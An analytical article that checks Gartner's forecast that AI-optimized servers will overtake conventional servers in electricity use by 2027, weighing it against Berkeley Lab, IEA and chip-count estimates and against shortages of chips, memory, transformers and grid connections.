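AI servers account for 55% of the 2030 total, or about 357 TWh. That is 84% of the electricity used by servers, with conventional servers using the remaining 68 TWh or so. If conventional servers used roughly that much throughout the decade, and AI servers' use grew by 40% to 50% a year to reach 357 TWh, AI servers would overtake conventional ones in the United States in 2026. This rough calculation makes Gartner's worldwide date of 2027 look reasonable, because the United States has a large share of the world's AI servers.

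The 357 TWh also implies that an AI server draws about 2.1 kW on average. At that rate, Gartner's 175 TWh for 2026 would power about 9.5 million servers worldwide. That is plausible, since the United States alone had 4.2 million accelerated servers in 2024 and was adding more than 1.5 million a year.

The laboratory's total also fits Gartner's world total better than it fits the IEA's. If the United States used 234 TWh in 2025, it accounted for 52% of Gartner's total. In 2030, 649 TWh would be at most 54% of Gartner's figure of over 1,200 TWh. Against the IEA's world totals, the US share would rise from 48% to 69%. In its April 2025 report, the IEA expected US data centers to use about 430 TWh in 2030. Because the two methods are so similar, Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments.

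The laboratory's and Gartner's figures agree less well for AI servers alone. In November 2025, Gartner forecast that AI-optimized servers would use 432 TWh worldwide in 2030. The laboratory's US figure is 83% of that, which leaves very little for China, Europe and everywhere else. Gartner has since raised its 2030 total and may have raised its AI figure too, but the laboratory's figure may also be too high.

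### Why idle power and utilization matter most

Smith and colleagues test the Reference Case with four scenarios, each changing one or two assumptions. They also combine all the low assumptions in one case and all the high ones in another, with slightly wider ranges for server lifetime and training utilization.

| Scenario | Change from the Reference Case | US data centers, 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
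|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | – | 649 | – |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer accelerators shipped | 578 | −11% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Accelerated servers last four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips shipped | 664 | +2% |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilization both 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +21% |
| All low assumptions | – | 521 | −20% |
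| All high assumptions | – | 843 | +30% |

A shorter lifetime lowers consumption because Smith and colleagues keep purchases the same. Servers retire earlier and buyers don't replace them, so the number of AI servers in 2030 drops from nearly 19 million to 16 million. Smith and colleagues reason that buyers already take expected lifetimes into account when ordering. If buyers replaced servers that failed early, consumption would fall less.

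The High Inference Energy scenario adds 133 TWh without adding any servers. For the eight-GPU machine above, the scenario raises average power during inference from 3.06 to 4.28 kW, or 40%. Raising only idle power would give 3.88 kW, and raising only utilization would give 3.57 kW, so idle power contributes more to the increase. During training, average power rises by only 3% because training servers are rarely idle.

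Smith and colleagues expect inference to account for about 80% of AI servers' power in 2030, up from 65% in 2024. With that weighting, average utilization across all AI servers is 32% in the Reference Case and 40% in the High Inference Energy scenario. Between the two scenarios, average power rises from 36% to 46% of rated power, a 28% increase, which matches the laboratory's published result.

Two assumptions about how companies run their servers therefore change the 2030 total more than a 15% cut in chip shipments does.

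### Measurements from one machine

The idle-power figure comes from a single server, an eight-GPU H100 machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory, another US government laboratory. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) report the measurements in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*.

| What the server was doing | Median power (kW) | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
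| Nothing (idle) | 1.86 | 18% |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 46% |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 61% |
| Training a language model | 7.92 | 78% |
| Stress test of GPUs and CPUs together | 8.43 | 83% |

Even in the stress test, which ran all the processors at full load, the server drew well below its 10.2 kW rating. Manufacturers set the rating high so that a building's wiring can handle every component drawing its maximum power at once.

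In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined these measurements with public benchmark data from a cloud company that trained models on up to 64 similar servers. The most demanding jobs averaged no more than 76% of rated power. Estimates based on the rating alone were off by 27% to 37%, compared with about 11% for a statistical model fitted to the measurements. Working power is therefore one of the better-supported numbers in the laboratory's calculation. The laboratory's figure of 70%, slightly below the measured maximum, allows for jobs that don't keep the GPUs fully busy.

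Berkeley Lab's formula is less certain at partial loads. While the Brookhaven server trained the image classifier in small batches, its GPUs averaged 36% utilization. The formula gives 3.9 kW at that level, but the server drew 4.68 kW, a fifth more. GPU utilization is not quite the same as the server utilization in the formula, so this is only weak evidence that lightly loaded servers use more electricity than the formula predicts. If they do, the estimates for inference are too low.

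None of these measurements covers a commercial server answering users' requests. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that operators may change the power settings to keep such servers more active between requests, because servers respond more slowly from a low-power state. They suggested that idle power could reach 50% of the rating. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed the 20% figure, but did not confirm that it still holds after customers install the servers and choose their own settings.

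The High Inference Energy scenario assumes idle power of only up to 30%. At 50%, with utilization still at 20%, the eight-GPU inference server would average 5.51 kW, nearly as much as a training server. If all AI servers idled at that level in 2030, their electricity use would rise from 357 to about 560 TWh. The US total would then be about 850 TWh, above the top of the laboratory's range even before any additional cooling. The experts offered a serious hypothesis but no measurement. A few months of meter readings from a large inference data center could settle much of the question.

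### Where the chip data are weak

IDC counts custom chips only worldwide, and Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States. Some are certainly elsewhere, since Google rents out its custom chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The laboratory found no data on how many are abroad, and the 15% cut in the Consolidated Deployment scenario is partly an allowance for them. Counting chips abroad as American would make the US figure too high, but it would not affect a worldwide forecast like Gartner's.

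The forecasts of chip shipments are a bigger problem. IDC's newer forecasts of shipments in 2030 are as much as 50% lower than in the data behind the previous edition, but its revenue forecasts rose substantially over the second half of 2025. This is partly because manufacturers are selling fewer but larger and more expensive chips. IDC now counts future high-end GPUs in units equivalent to Nvidia's B300, based on the amount of silicon in them. Power use rises with the amount of silicon, so halving the number of chips doesn't halve the electricity. The laboratory's new projection for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the previous edition's range.

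Still, the scenarios change shipments by only 15% in either direction, which is little compared with past revisions, so the range of 521 to 843 TWh is probably too narrow. Smith and colleagues also chose not to model a shortage of grid power or any other break from current trends. They note that chip forecasts are especially uncertain beyond the six months to two years covered by product orders. That period includes Gartner's 2027 crossover but not 2030.

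Even past consumption is uncertain. Smith and colleagues lowered their estimates for earlier years, mainly because IDC had reduced its count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 and because they revised their assumptions about inference. McCarthy (2026) reported for Canary Media that the Energy Institute, a professional body, put US data center consumption in 2025 at nearly 313 TWh, a third more than the laboratory's 234 TWh. The Energy Institute also put the US share of the world total at nearly 40%, which implies around 800 TWh worldwide. Gartner and the IEA both estimate less than 500 TWh, so the Energy Institute is probably counting more kinds of facility.

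Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the laboratory's results, because IDC and another research firm, Omdia, sell the data behind them. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) raised this concern and presented an open model that starts from chip manufacturing capacity. It estimated that US AI servers would use an average of 174 TWh a year from 2024 to 2030, within a range of 147 to 245 TWh. Cooling and other overhead account for about 11% of the average, which leaves 155 TWh for the servers themselves.

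This average is compatible with the laboratory's much larger figure for 2030. If US AI servers used between 30 and 60 TWh in 2024 and their use grew at a steady rate to 357 TWh in 2030, it would average between 142 and 174 TWh a year over the seven years. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups started from different data.

### Counting chips worldwide

Two other estimates start from chips and cover the whole world, so they can be compared with Gartner's 95 TWh for 2025.

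De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, started with a bottleneck at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. Nearly all of these chips need a process that joins the processor and its memory in a single package, and analysts publish estimates of how much of this packaging TSMC can do. From that capacity and the size of each chip, de Vries-Gao worked out how many accelerators Nvidia and AMD could have produced in 2023 and 2024. He then estimated their electricity use in four steps:

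- The Nvidia and AMD chips had a combined rated power of 3.8 GW. If TSMC's other customers used power in proportion to their share of the packaging, the total was 6.7 GW.
- The rest of each server adds at least 79%, which gives 6.8 to 12.0 GW.
- At 65% of rated power, and with another 20% for cooling and other overhead, the actual draw is 5.3 to 9.4 GW.
- Over a full year, that comes to 46 to 82 TWh.

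This range looks lower than Gartner's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the range includes cooling, which Gartner lists separately, and leaves out every chip made in 2025. De Vries-Gao estimated that with those chips, power draw could reach 23 GW by the end of 2025.

*The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, a follow-up study, compares the 23 GW figure with the 47.4 GW that all data centers drew on average in 2024 and concludes that AI's share would be almost half. But this compares a peak at the end of 2025 with an average for 2024. If AI's draw rose steadily from 9.4 to 23 GW during 2025, it averaged 16.2 GW, or 142 TWh over the year. That is 32% of Gartner's total for 2025 and 29% of the IEA's.

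Excluding the 20% overhead lowers the estimate from 142 TWh to 118 TWh for the servers alone, somewhat more than Gartner's 95 TWh. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that servers average 65% of their rated power. The laboratory's assumptions, with its 2024 mix of training and inference, imply an average of only about 40%, which would reduce the estimate to about 73 TWh.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, counts chips differently. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips from company revenue, prices and disclosures for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, after multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure.

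A constant draw of 30 GW would use 263 TWh over a year, nearly three times Gartner's figure. But the chips would draw 30 GW only if they all ran at full power at once, and many arrived late in the year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. The electricity needed to run it probably grew somewhat less, since newer chips do more computing per watt.

To compare this with Gartner's figure for servers, one can divide the 30 GW by 2.5 to get the power of the chips alone, then add de Vries-Gao's 79% for the rest of the server. This gives 21.5 GW at the end of the year. If capacity doubled or tripled during 2025, it averaged between 14.3 and 16.1 GW. At 40% to 65% of rated power, the servers would have used 50 to 92 TWh.

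| Estimate for 2025 | What it covers | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | AI-optimized servers | 95 |
| de Vries-Gao, as published | Servers with chips made in 2023 and 2024, plus cooling and other overhead | 46–82 |
| de Vries-Gao, adjusted | Servers only, including chips made in 2025 | 73–118 |
| Epoch AI, adjusted | Servers only, average for the year | 50–92 |

Gartner's figure is in the middle of one adjusted range and just above the other. The uncertainty is wider than either range, because Epoch AI's estimates for most chips span a factor of about two. The counts also depend on what qualifies as an AI chip. IDC's data imply that the United States alone received about 5.1 million GPUs in 2024, whereas de Vries-Gao estimated that Nvidia and AMD could have made only about 4 million that year for the whole world. IDC probably includes smaller GPUs that don't need TSMC's advanced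 packaging. These add many units to the count but use relatively little electricity.

Chip counts therefore support Gartner's starting point but don't establish it precisely. They also give some support to its growth rate. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a July New York Times article that cites Epoch AI's count of about 20 million AI chips in data centers, a number expected to double roughly every nine months. That would be about 150% growth a year, well above the growth Gartner forecasts for AI-optimized servers' electricity use, which is 84% in 2026 and 48% in 2027. However, Epoch AI generally counts chips when they are delivered, and some may wait for a data center with enough power to run them.

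## Whether conventional servers will stay flat

Chip counts help test Gartner's figures for AI servers, but not for conventional ones. Gartner expects conventional servers' electricity use to grow by only 1.8% a year from 2025 to 2027. Demand for ordinary computing is growing faster than that, so for the forecast to hold, either conventional servers must do more work per kilowatt-hour or some of the added work must run on other machines.

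The difference matters after 2027 because efficiency gains tend to last, while displacement by AI may be temporary. If a company moves a job from CPUs to accelerators, the electricity use moves permanently to Gartner's AI row. But if a company can't get a conventional server because AI buyers have taken the parts, it may buy the server later.

### How conventional servers can do more with the same electricity

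A lightly used server wastes most of its electricity. Smith and colleagues assume that a conventional server draws at least 30% of its maximum power when idle, and that power rises linearly with utilization. At that minimum, a 500-watt server would draw 150 watts when idle, 185 watts at 10% utilization and 220 watts at 20%. Two such servers at 10% would draw 370 watts together, while one server doing the work of both would draw 220 watts, or 41% less.

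Virtualization software makes this possible by dividing one physical server into several virtual ones, so programs that used to need a machine each can share one. Smith and colleagues assume that average utilization in companies' own data centers rises from 10% in 2014 to 20% in 2030, and that it is 10 percentage points higher in colocation data centers.

Newer processors also let each server do more work. By 2025, some had 192 cores (separate processing units on one chip), so a server with one processor can now do work that used to take two processors. One-socket servers, which have room for a single processor, made up 7% of US shipments in 2018, and Smith and colleagues expect them to make up about 30% in 2028. Companies can often replace several old servers with one new one.

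Moving work to large cloud data centers can lower Gartner's figure for conventional servers, because cloud companies can keep their servers busier and so need fewer of them. They also use less electricity for cooling, but Gartner counts that saving under cooling and other infrastructure.

Some of these gains are running out. Smith and colleagues assume that idle power stops falling as a share of maximum power after 2026.

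However, Smith and colleagues expect servers with four or more CPUs and no accelerators to fall below 0.5% of US shipments by 2030, because the most demanding work is moving to accelerated servers.

### The 2010s and what followed

Efficiency gains have kept data center electricity use nearly flat before. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the world's data centers used 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although the number of compute instances (virtual machines and similar units of work) grew by 550%. Electricity use per instance therefore fell by about 20% a year.

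That plateau has ended. The IEA estimates that data center electricity use grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024. AI accounts for part of this growth, but Smith and colleagues found that conventional servers' electricity use also kept growing in the United States between 2018 and 2024.

The number of US servers grew from 16.3 million in 2018, nearly all of them conventional, to 30.9 million in 2024. About 26.7 million of the servers in 2024 had no accelerators, 64% more than in 2018.

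Much of the past growth in the installed base of conventional servers probably came from companies keeping them longer. Smith and colleagues assume that these servers lasted 4.4 years until 2019 and 5.7 years from 2023. If companies bought the same number each year, that change alone would make the installed base 30% larger. They assume that lifetimes don't increase further, so in their model this source of growth has stopped.

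They project 29.6 million conventional servers in 2030, 11% more than the 26.7 million in 2024. The real increase is slightly larger, because the 2024 figure includes some CPU-only AI servers that the 2030 figure leaves out.

Smith and colleagues' results imply that conventional servers will use about 68 TWh in 2030. In 2024, infrastructure used 31% of the 192 TWh total and networking used 4.5%. If storage used another 5%, all servers together used about 114 TWh. If AI servers used 30 to 60 TWh of that, conventional servers used 54 to 84 TWh. Reaching 68 TWh in 2030 would then mean a change of roughly −3.5% to +4% a year.

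This supports Gartner's view more than the IEA's 2025 projection of 9% annual growth for conventional servers, though it covers only the United States. It also relies on shipment data from before December 2025, and the market has changed a lot since then.

### Shortages in 2026

In early 2026, manufacturers could not make enough conventional servers. Revenue from servers without accelerators fell slightly in the first quarter, according to IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Manufacturers blamed shortages of memory, storage chips, CPUs and hard drives. Seminara described the decline as a pause caused by limited supply rather than weaker demand.

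AI caused part of the shortage. Digital Today, citing The Register, reported that memory makers prioritized more profitable AI servers and GPUs, leaving too few parts for general servers. In April, I-Connect007 carried a similar finding from the research firm TrendForce.

The average price of a server without accelerators also rose, from about $9,800 in the second quarter of 2025 to nearly $13,000 a year later, according to IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

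The effect on buyers is less clear. Seminara and Fernandez found that companies kept buying in the first quarter despite higher prices. DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026) reported that shipments from brand-name manufacturers fell 5.6% in the second quarter from the first, partly because ordinary companies resisted the price increases. Large American cloud companies bought 11.6% more servers in the same quarter. This is good evidence that parts shortages and prices have held back some conventional purchases, but weaker evidence that companies are cutting those purchases to pay for AI.

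DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, has repeatedly pushed back its forecast of when quarterly server shipments worldwide will pass five million. In May, its analyst Hsiao expected this in the second quarter, and in August DIGITIMES expected it in the third. In November, Lee and Li (2026), in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*, put fourth-quarter shipments at 4.89 million, 5.5% more than in the third quarter. That implies about 4.64 million for the third quarter, which is at least 7% below the August forecast if DIGITIMES counted servers the same way both times.

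A shortage reduces electricity use less than it reduces purchases, because companies can keep older, less efficient servers running until new ones arrive. The shortage makes rapid growth before 2028 less likely but builds up demand for later. Seminara and Fernandez expect supply to improve through 2027, and IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts that memory prices will keep rising until at least the second half of that year. Much of any catch-up in purchases would come too late to affect the 2027 crossover.

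### AI agents also need CPUs

The best argument against a flat forecast is that AI also needs conventional computing. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. The model usually runs on accelerators, but the agent may also search a database, open web pages, or write and test software. Most of that work runs on CPUs. Hsiao found that coding agents such as Claude Code had made cloud companies shift purchases towards general-purpose servers.

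Data centers built for AI also need more CPUs per accelerator. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* (2026) describes a move from one CPU for every eight GPUs towards one for each GPU in clusters that run trained models.

Chipmakers report very strong demand:

- Intel's data center and AI revenue rose by 78% in the third quarter of 2026, to $7.3 billion, its fastest growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). It could have sold more. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan blamed manufacturing problems and a shortage of packaging materials, and said that an October explosion at a factory in Israel would also affect shipments in the fourth quarter, as reported by Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*.
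- AMD's server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled in the same quarter, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. Chief executive Lisa Su called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". AMD has also designed a rack that holds up to 144 processors and no accelerators.

AMD's forecasts have risen just as quickly. Earlier in 2026 it expected the server CPU market to exceed $120 billion by 2030, according to Wccftech's *AMD Doubles Server CPU Forecast to $120 Billion*. By July, AMD (2026) expected about $220 billion, up from $26 billion in 2025. AMD sells these chips, so it has an interest in a high forecast.

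Independent researchers have also raised their forecasts. IDC has increased its forecast for servers without accelerators because of agents and inference. TrendForce expects server CPU shipments to grow by 31% in 2026 and more than 40% in 2027, according to TMTPost's *机构：预估服务器CPU今年出货增幅31%，2027年出货量有望增逾40%* (2026).

An executive at a company that builds systems with Intel chips told Martin that the company's business customers were not yet building data centers for AI agents, though he expected them to run more AI models on their own premises.

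### What the shipments mean for electricity use

CPU sales grow much faster than the number of conventional servers because prices inflate revenue and many of the CPUs go into AI servers. DIGITIMES's *Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施* (2026) forecasts shipments of 48.6 million server CPUs in 2027, including 35.3 million for general-purpose servers and 9.8 million for AI servers. The AI server figure is 84% higher than in 2026.

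Counts of whole servers are more useful here. TrendForce expected total shipments to grow by 12.8% in 2026 (*Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*, 2026). IDC now expects about 12%. Hsiao's *Global server market and shipments, 2026* has the highest forecast, 19.2%, which predates the disappointing second half of the year.

Stolarski and colleagues reported that shipments of servers without accelerators were 16.7% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier. Their revenue and price figures imply about four million machines. Some of these may not be running yet, since Stolarski and colleagues also found that buyers were ordering early to avoid shortages and further price increases.

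A 16.7% increase in purchases raises the number of servers in use by far less than 16.7%. If servers last 5.7 years, as Smith and colleagues assume for the United States, one year's purchases are less than a fifth of the servers in use. Suppose purchases in 2025 only replaced retired machines, and purchases in 2026 and 2027 are both 16.7% higher than in 2025. The average number of servers in use would then grow by 1.5% in 2026 and 2.9% in 2027. Gartner forecasts that their electricity use will grow by 1.2% and 2.4% in those years.

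The match is encouraging, but it holds only if new servers draw about as much power as old ones. If the servers bought in 2026 and 2027 drew a third more on average, conventional servers' electricity use would grow by 7% a year, the rate the IEA projects for conventional data centers. Such an increase is plausible because newer servers have more cores and AI agents may keep them busier. Gartner's forecast for conventional servers is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

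### Which row agents' servers belong in

Part of this growth may not belong in Gartner's conventional row. IDC counts any server sold without a built-in accelerator as "non-accelerated", even if the buyer uses it only for AI. Smith and colleagues put CPU-only servers designed for AI in their AI category. AMD divides the CPU market into chips that support accelerators, chips for agents and general-purpose chips. GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* quotes Su as saying agents are the largest part.

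More demand for CPU-only servers that run agents would bring the crossover closer if Gartner counts them as AI-optimized, but delay it if Gartner counts them as conventional.

Gartner's 2027 forecast puts AI-optimized servers 58 TWh above conventional servers. Moving 29 TWh from the AI-optimized category to the conventional one would close the gap, because it would lower one total and raise the other by the same amount. At an average of 500 watts each, that would be 6.6 million servers, or roughly 40% of current annual shipments of servers without accelerators. The definition of an AI-optimized server is therefore unlikely to determine which category uses more electricity in 2027, unless Gartner already counts millions of CPU-only servers as AI-optimized.

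### How much growth would prevent the crossover

Gartner forecasts that AI-optimized servers will use 258 TWh in 2027. Conventional servers' electricity use would have to grow by 15.6% a year from 2025 to match that. The table shows how fast AI-optimized servers' use would have to grow to catch up if conventional servers' use grew more slowly.

| Conventional growth per year | Conventional servers, 2027 (TWh) | AI growth per year needed to match |
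|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (Gartner) | 200 | 45% |
| 7% (IEA, conventional data centers) | 221 | 53% |
| 9% (IEA's 2025 model, servers only) | 229 | 55% |
| 12% | 242 | 60% |
| 15.6% | 258 | 65% |

Growth of 15.6% a year would be very hard to reach by adding servers alone. Under the same assumptions, companies would have to buy more than twice as many conventional servers as in 2025, starting in January 2026. Even if they bought 16.7% more and retired none of their old ones, conventional servers' electricity use would reach only about 252 TWh.

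Higher power per server could make up the difference, but with normal retirements and 16.7% more purchases, the new servers would need to draw about twice as much power as those already in use.

TrendForce's CPU forecast provides a harder test. If every additional CPU goes into a conventional server, the installed base of CPUs is replaced every 5.7 years, and each new CPU accounts for as much electricity as an old one, conventional servers would use about 218 TWh in 2027. To reach 258 TWh, each new CPU would have to account for about 50% more electricity than an old one. That is possible, but the calculation already counts all the CPUs that will go into AI servers as if they were going into conventional ones.

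A boom in agents would also increase the use of AI servers, because every agent needs a model. Hsiao found that agents had increased the use of accelerators as well as CPUs. Conventional servers could stay ahead only if their growth rose sharply and AI servers fell short of Gartner's forecast.

More moderate growth in conventional servers' electricity use could still delay the crossover if AI-optimized servers' use grows more slowly than Gartner forecasts. The IEA put growth at AI-focused data centers at 50% in 2025. At that annual rate, AI-optimized servers would go from Gartner's 95 TWh in 2025 to 214 TWh in 2027. That is more than the 200 TWh Gartner forecasts for conventional servers, but less than the 221 TWh they would use with 7% annual growth. The crossover would then come in 2028.

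### What would show that the assumption is wrong

Shipment figures alone can't show whether conventional servers' electricity use will stay flat. If power draw per server and server lifetimes stayed the same, purchases would have to be about 55% higher than in 2025 to produce growth of 7% a year by 2027. IDC's quarterly reports would show an increase that large. But a smaller increase could have the same effect if companies also kept old servers longer or bought servers that draw more power.

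The most useful missing number is the average power that newly installed conventional servers draw under real workloads. Cloud companies have this information but rarely publish it by server type. Figures on server retirements would also help, because a company that adds new servers without switching off old ones gains little from consolidation.

Gartner's next estimate for 2026 will be another test. Growth of 7% would put conventional servers' electricity use at about 207 TWh, compared with the 195 TWh Gartner forecast in June. If Gartner raised its estimate that much without changing which servers it counts as conventional, it would mean their electricity use was no longer nearly flat.

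## How fast AI servers can be built and supplied with power

Faster growth in conventional servers could delay the crossover by about a year, but slower growth in AI servers could delay it by two or three, because forecasts for AI servers vary much more. Growth in AI servers depends on how many of them companies want and how many they can buy, house and power.

### Spending on AI data centers

The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and planned about 75% more for 2026, according to the IEA. Much of this money goes to data centers and their equipment. The latest results suggest the companies will meet or exceed their plans. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, up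 from about $640 billion planned in January. Including SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, the expected total is as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Fitzgerald thinks the first four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has already sold most of its 2027 capacity, not counting its general computing service, EC2, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*.

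In Gartner's forecast, AI-optimized servers draw about 9 GW more on average in 2026 than in 2025, and the increase in 2027 is slightly larger. If servers average 40% to 65% of their rated power, the range used earlier to check Gartner's 2025 figure, companies would have to switch on new AI servers rated at 14 to 24 GW in total each year to meet the forecast.

The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data center, including its servers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At that price, $720–740 billion would pay for 14 to 18 GW. Some of the money goes to warehouses, conventional servers and sites that will open later, and higher memory prices have made servers more expensive since the IEA's estimate. But many other companies are also building AI data centers. This rough calculation doesn't rule out Gartner's forecast on financial grounds.

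### Why efficiency has not reduced electricity use

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported a 33-fold reduction in energy per text prompt in the year to May 2025. Better chips explain only part of this, since leading AI chips do 30–40% more computing per watt each year. Much of the rest comes from software, such as smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones, and systems that process many requests together.

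Simple text answers now use very little electricity. If AI answered every conventional internet search, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use today.

But people are using AI more, and for harder tasks. According to the IEA, major AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, agents call a model repeatedly, and video generation can take thousands of times more energy than text. The IEA estimates that a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours of GPU electricity for a text answer, but about 50 watt-hours to reason through a moderately complex agent task.

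Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If each task took a tenth as much energy as before, the data centers would have done 15 times as much work. If the number of users also tripled, work per user would have risen fivefold. That could happen if just one query in 250 became an agent task that uses a thousand times as much energy. This calculation is rough because data centers also use electricity to train models and keep idle servers ready.

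A more direct reason efficiency gains don't immediately reduce consumption is that the same servers can handle more tasks when each task takes less computing. Electricity use falls only if companies leave servers idle or buy fewer of them, and they have little reason to do either while customers are waiting for capacity. Meta told investors it expected to make its AI system Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same quarter, it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, Fitzgerald reported.

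If demand for AI slowed, efficiency gains could start to reduce server purchases. The spending figures show no sign of that yet.

### Chips, transformers and grid connections

Companies can put up a data center faster than they can get some of the equipment and power for it.

| What companies need | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data center building | 12–18 months, or up to two years for the largest sites |
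| New memory chip factory | About two years |
| Transformers | Two to three years |
| Gas turbines | About five years |
| Grid connection | As long as five to ten years in many places |

The building times come from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the others from the IEA.

Advanced packaging was one of the main limits on AI server production in 2025, and de Vries-Gao based his estimates on it. By early 2026, the supply of high-bandwidth memory had also become a limit. This fast memory sits next to the processor and takes three times as much silicon to make as the same amount of ordinary memory. AI systems also need more of it with each generation. Leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023, and the IEA expects them to have over 1,000 by 2027. It expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of that year.

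Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Gartner's forecast requires 14 to 24 GW, which is within that limit, but only barely if servers average just 40% of their rated power.

Transformers and grid connections take so long to get that new orders will do little to increase the number of servers that can run in 2027. Most servers running that year will be in buildings that already have their equipment and a power supply, or will soon. The long waits have more effect on how many servers can run in 2030.

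### Power plants at data centers

Developers who can't get a grid connection soon enough can generate their own electricity, usually from gas. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) attributes this trend to grid delays and the large profits from opening early. The biggest data center to have relied mainly on its own power plant is in Tennessee. It started with over 400 megawatts of gas turbines and scaled them back after receiving a 150-megawatt grid connection.

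The main technical problem with gas turbines is reliability. A turbine is typically available for 85% to 95% of the year, while data centers aim for at least 99.999%. Developers therefore need spare turbines, and the IEA estimates that they must install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data center uses. This raises the cost of electricity, which the IEA estimates at $180–220 per megawatt-hour in the United States with less reliable turbines, compared with as little as $60 for large grid customers in some states. Developers also need batteries, because the power draw of AI servers can change faster than turbines can respond.

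Gas turbines are scarce, so building an on-site power plant may take as long as waiting for the grid. Early in 2026, the IEA counted 5.6 GW of gas capacity under construction at data centers and over 70 GW in development. It expects 15 to 27 GW to be installed by 2030, enough to serve 9 to 20 GW of data center demand, excluding spare turbines. Even if this usable capacity ran nonstop, it would supply 79 to 175 TWh a year, or 7% to 15% of Gartner's total for 2030. On-site gas can get some large AI sites running sooner, but most data centers will still need the grid.

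### Whether grids will fall short by 2030

Gartner warns that by 2030 grids will fall short of what new data centers need. This is plausible for some regions but misleading about the world's electricity supply. The IEA projects that data centers will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in demand.

The power shortages are local. Data centers already use 20% to 30% of the electricity in some places where they cluster. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked to connect 16 GW of data centers, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW.

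The IEA instead treats the same bottlenecks as a near-term limit that will ease as factories and grids catch up. Under Gartner's figures, data centers would add 137 TWh in 2027 and then an average of at least 166 TWh a year through 2030, so growth would speed up just as grids fell short. That could happen if companies wanted to build even more than Gartner forecasts, but Gartner has not published an estimate of this unmet demand.

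The lead times support the IEA's view that the constraints are tightest in the next few years. They don't show that the IEA's total for 2030 is right, because overall growth can be rapid even when individual projects face long waits. BloombergNEF also describes severe grid delays, yet it expects data centers to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, almost twice as much as in the IEA's Base Case.

### Planned projects that may never open

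The strongest reason to doubt high forecasts is that developers have announced far more data centers than they will build. In Texas, requests to connect large electricity users, mostly data centers, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. A developer can request power in several places for a single project, and an application alone doesn't show that the developer has customers or funding.

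Customers often withdraw requests for power when the requests become expensive. BloombergNEF found that after the utility Ohio Power required large customers to make financial commitments, the capacity they requested fell from over 30 GW to 13 GW.

Of the 277 GW of planned capacity tracked by the consultancy Aurora Energy Research, 145 GW belongs to companies that have never operated a data center, the newsletter Data Center Richness reported. Another 51 GW belongs to companies planning at least ten times their existing capacity. Oliver Kerr, who runs Aurora's North American business, expects significantly lower growth in electricity demand than some other forecasters do.

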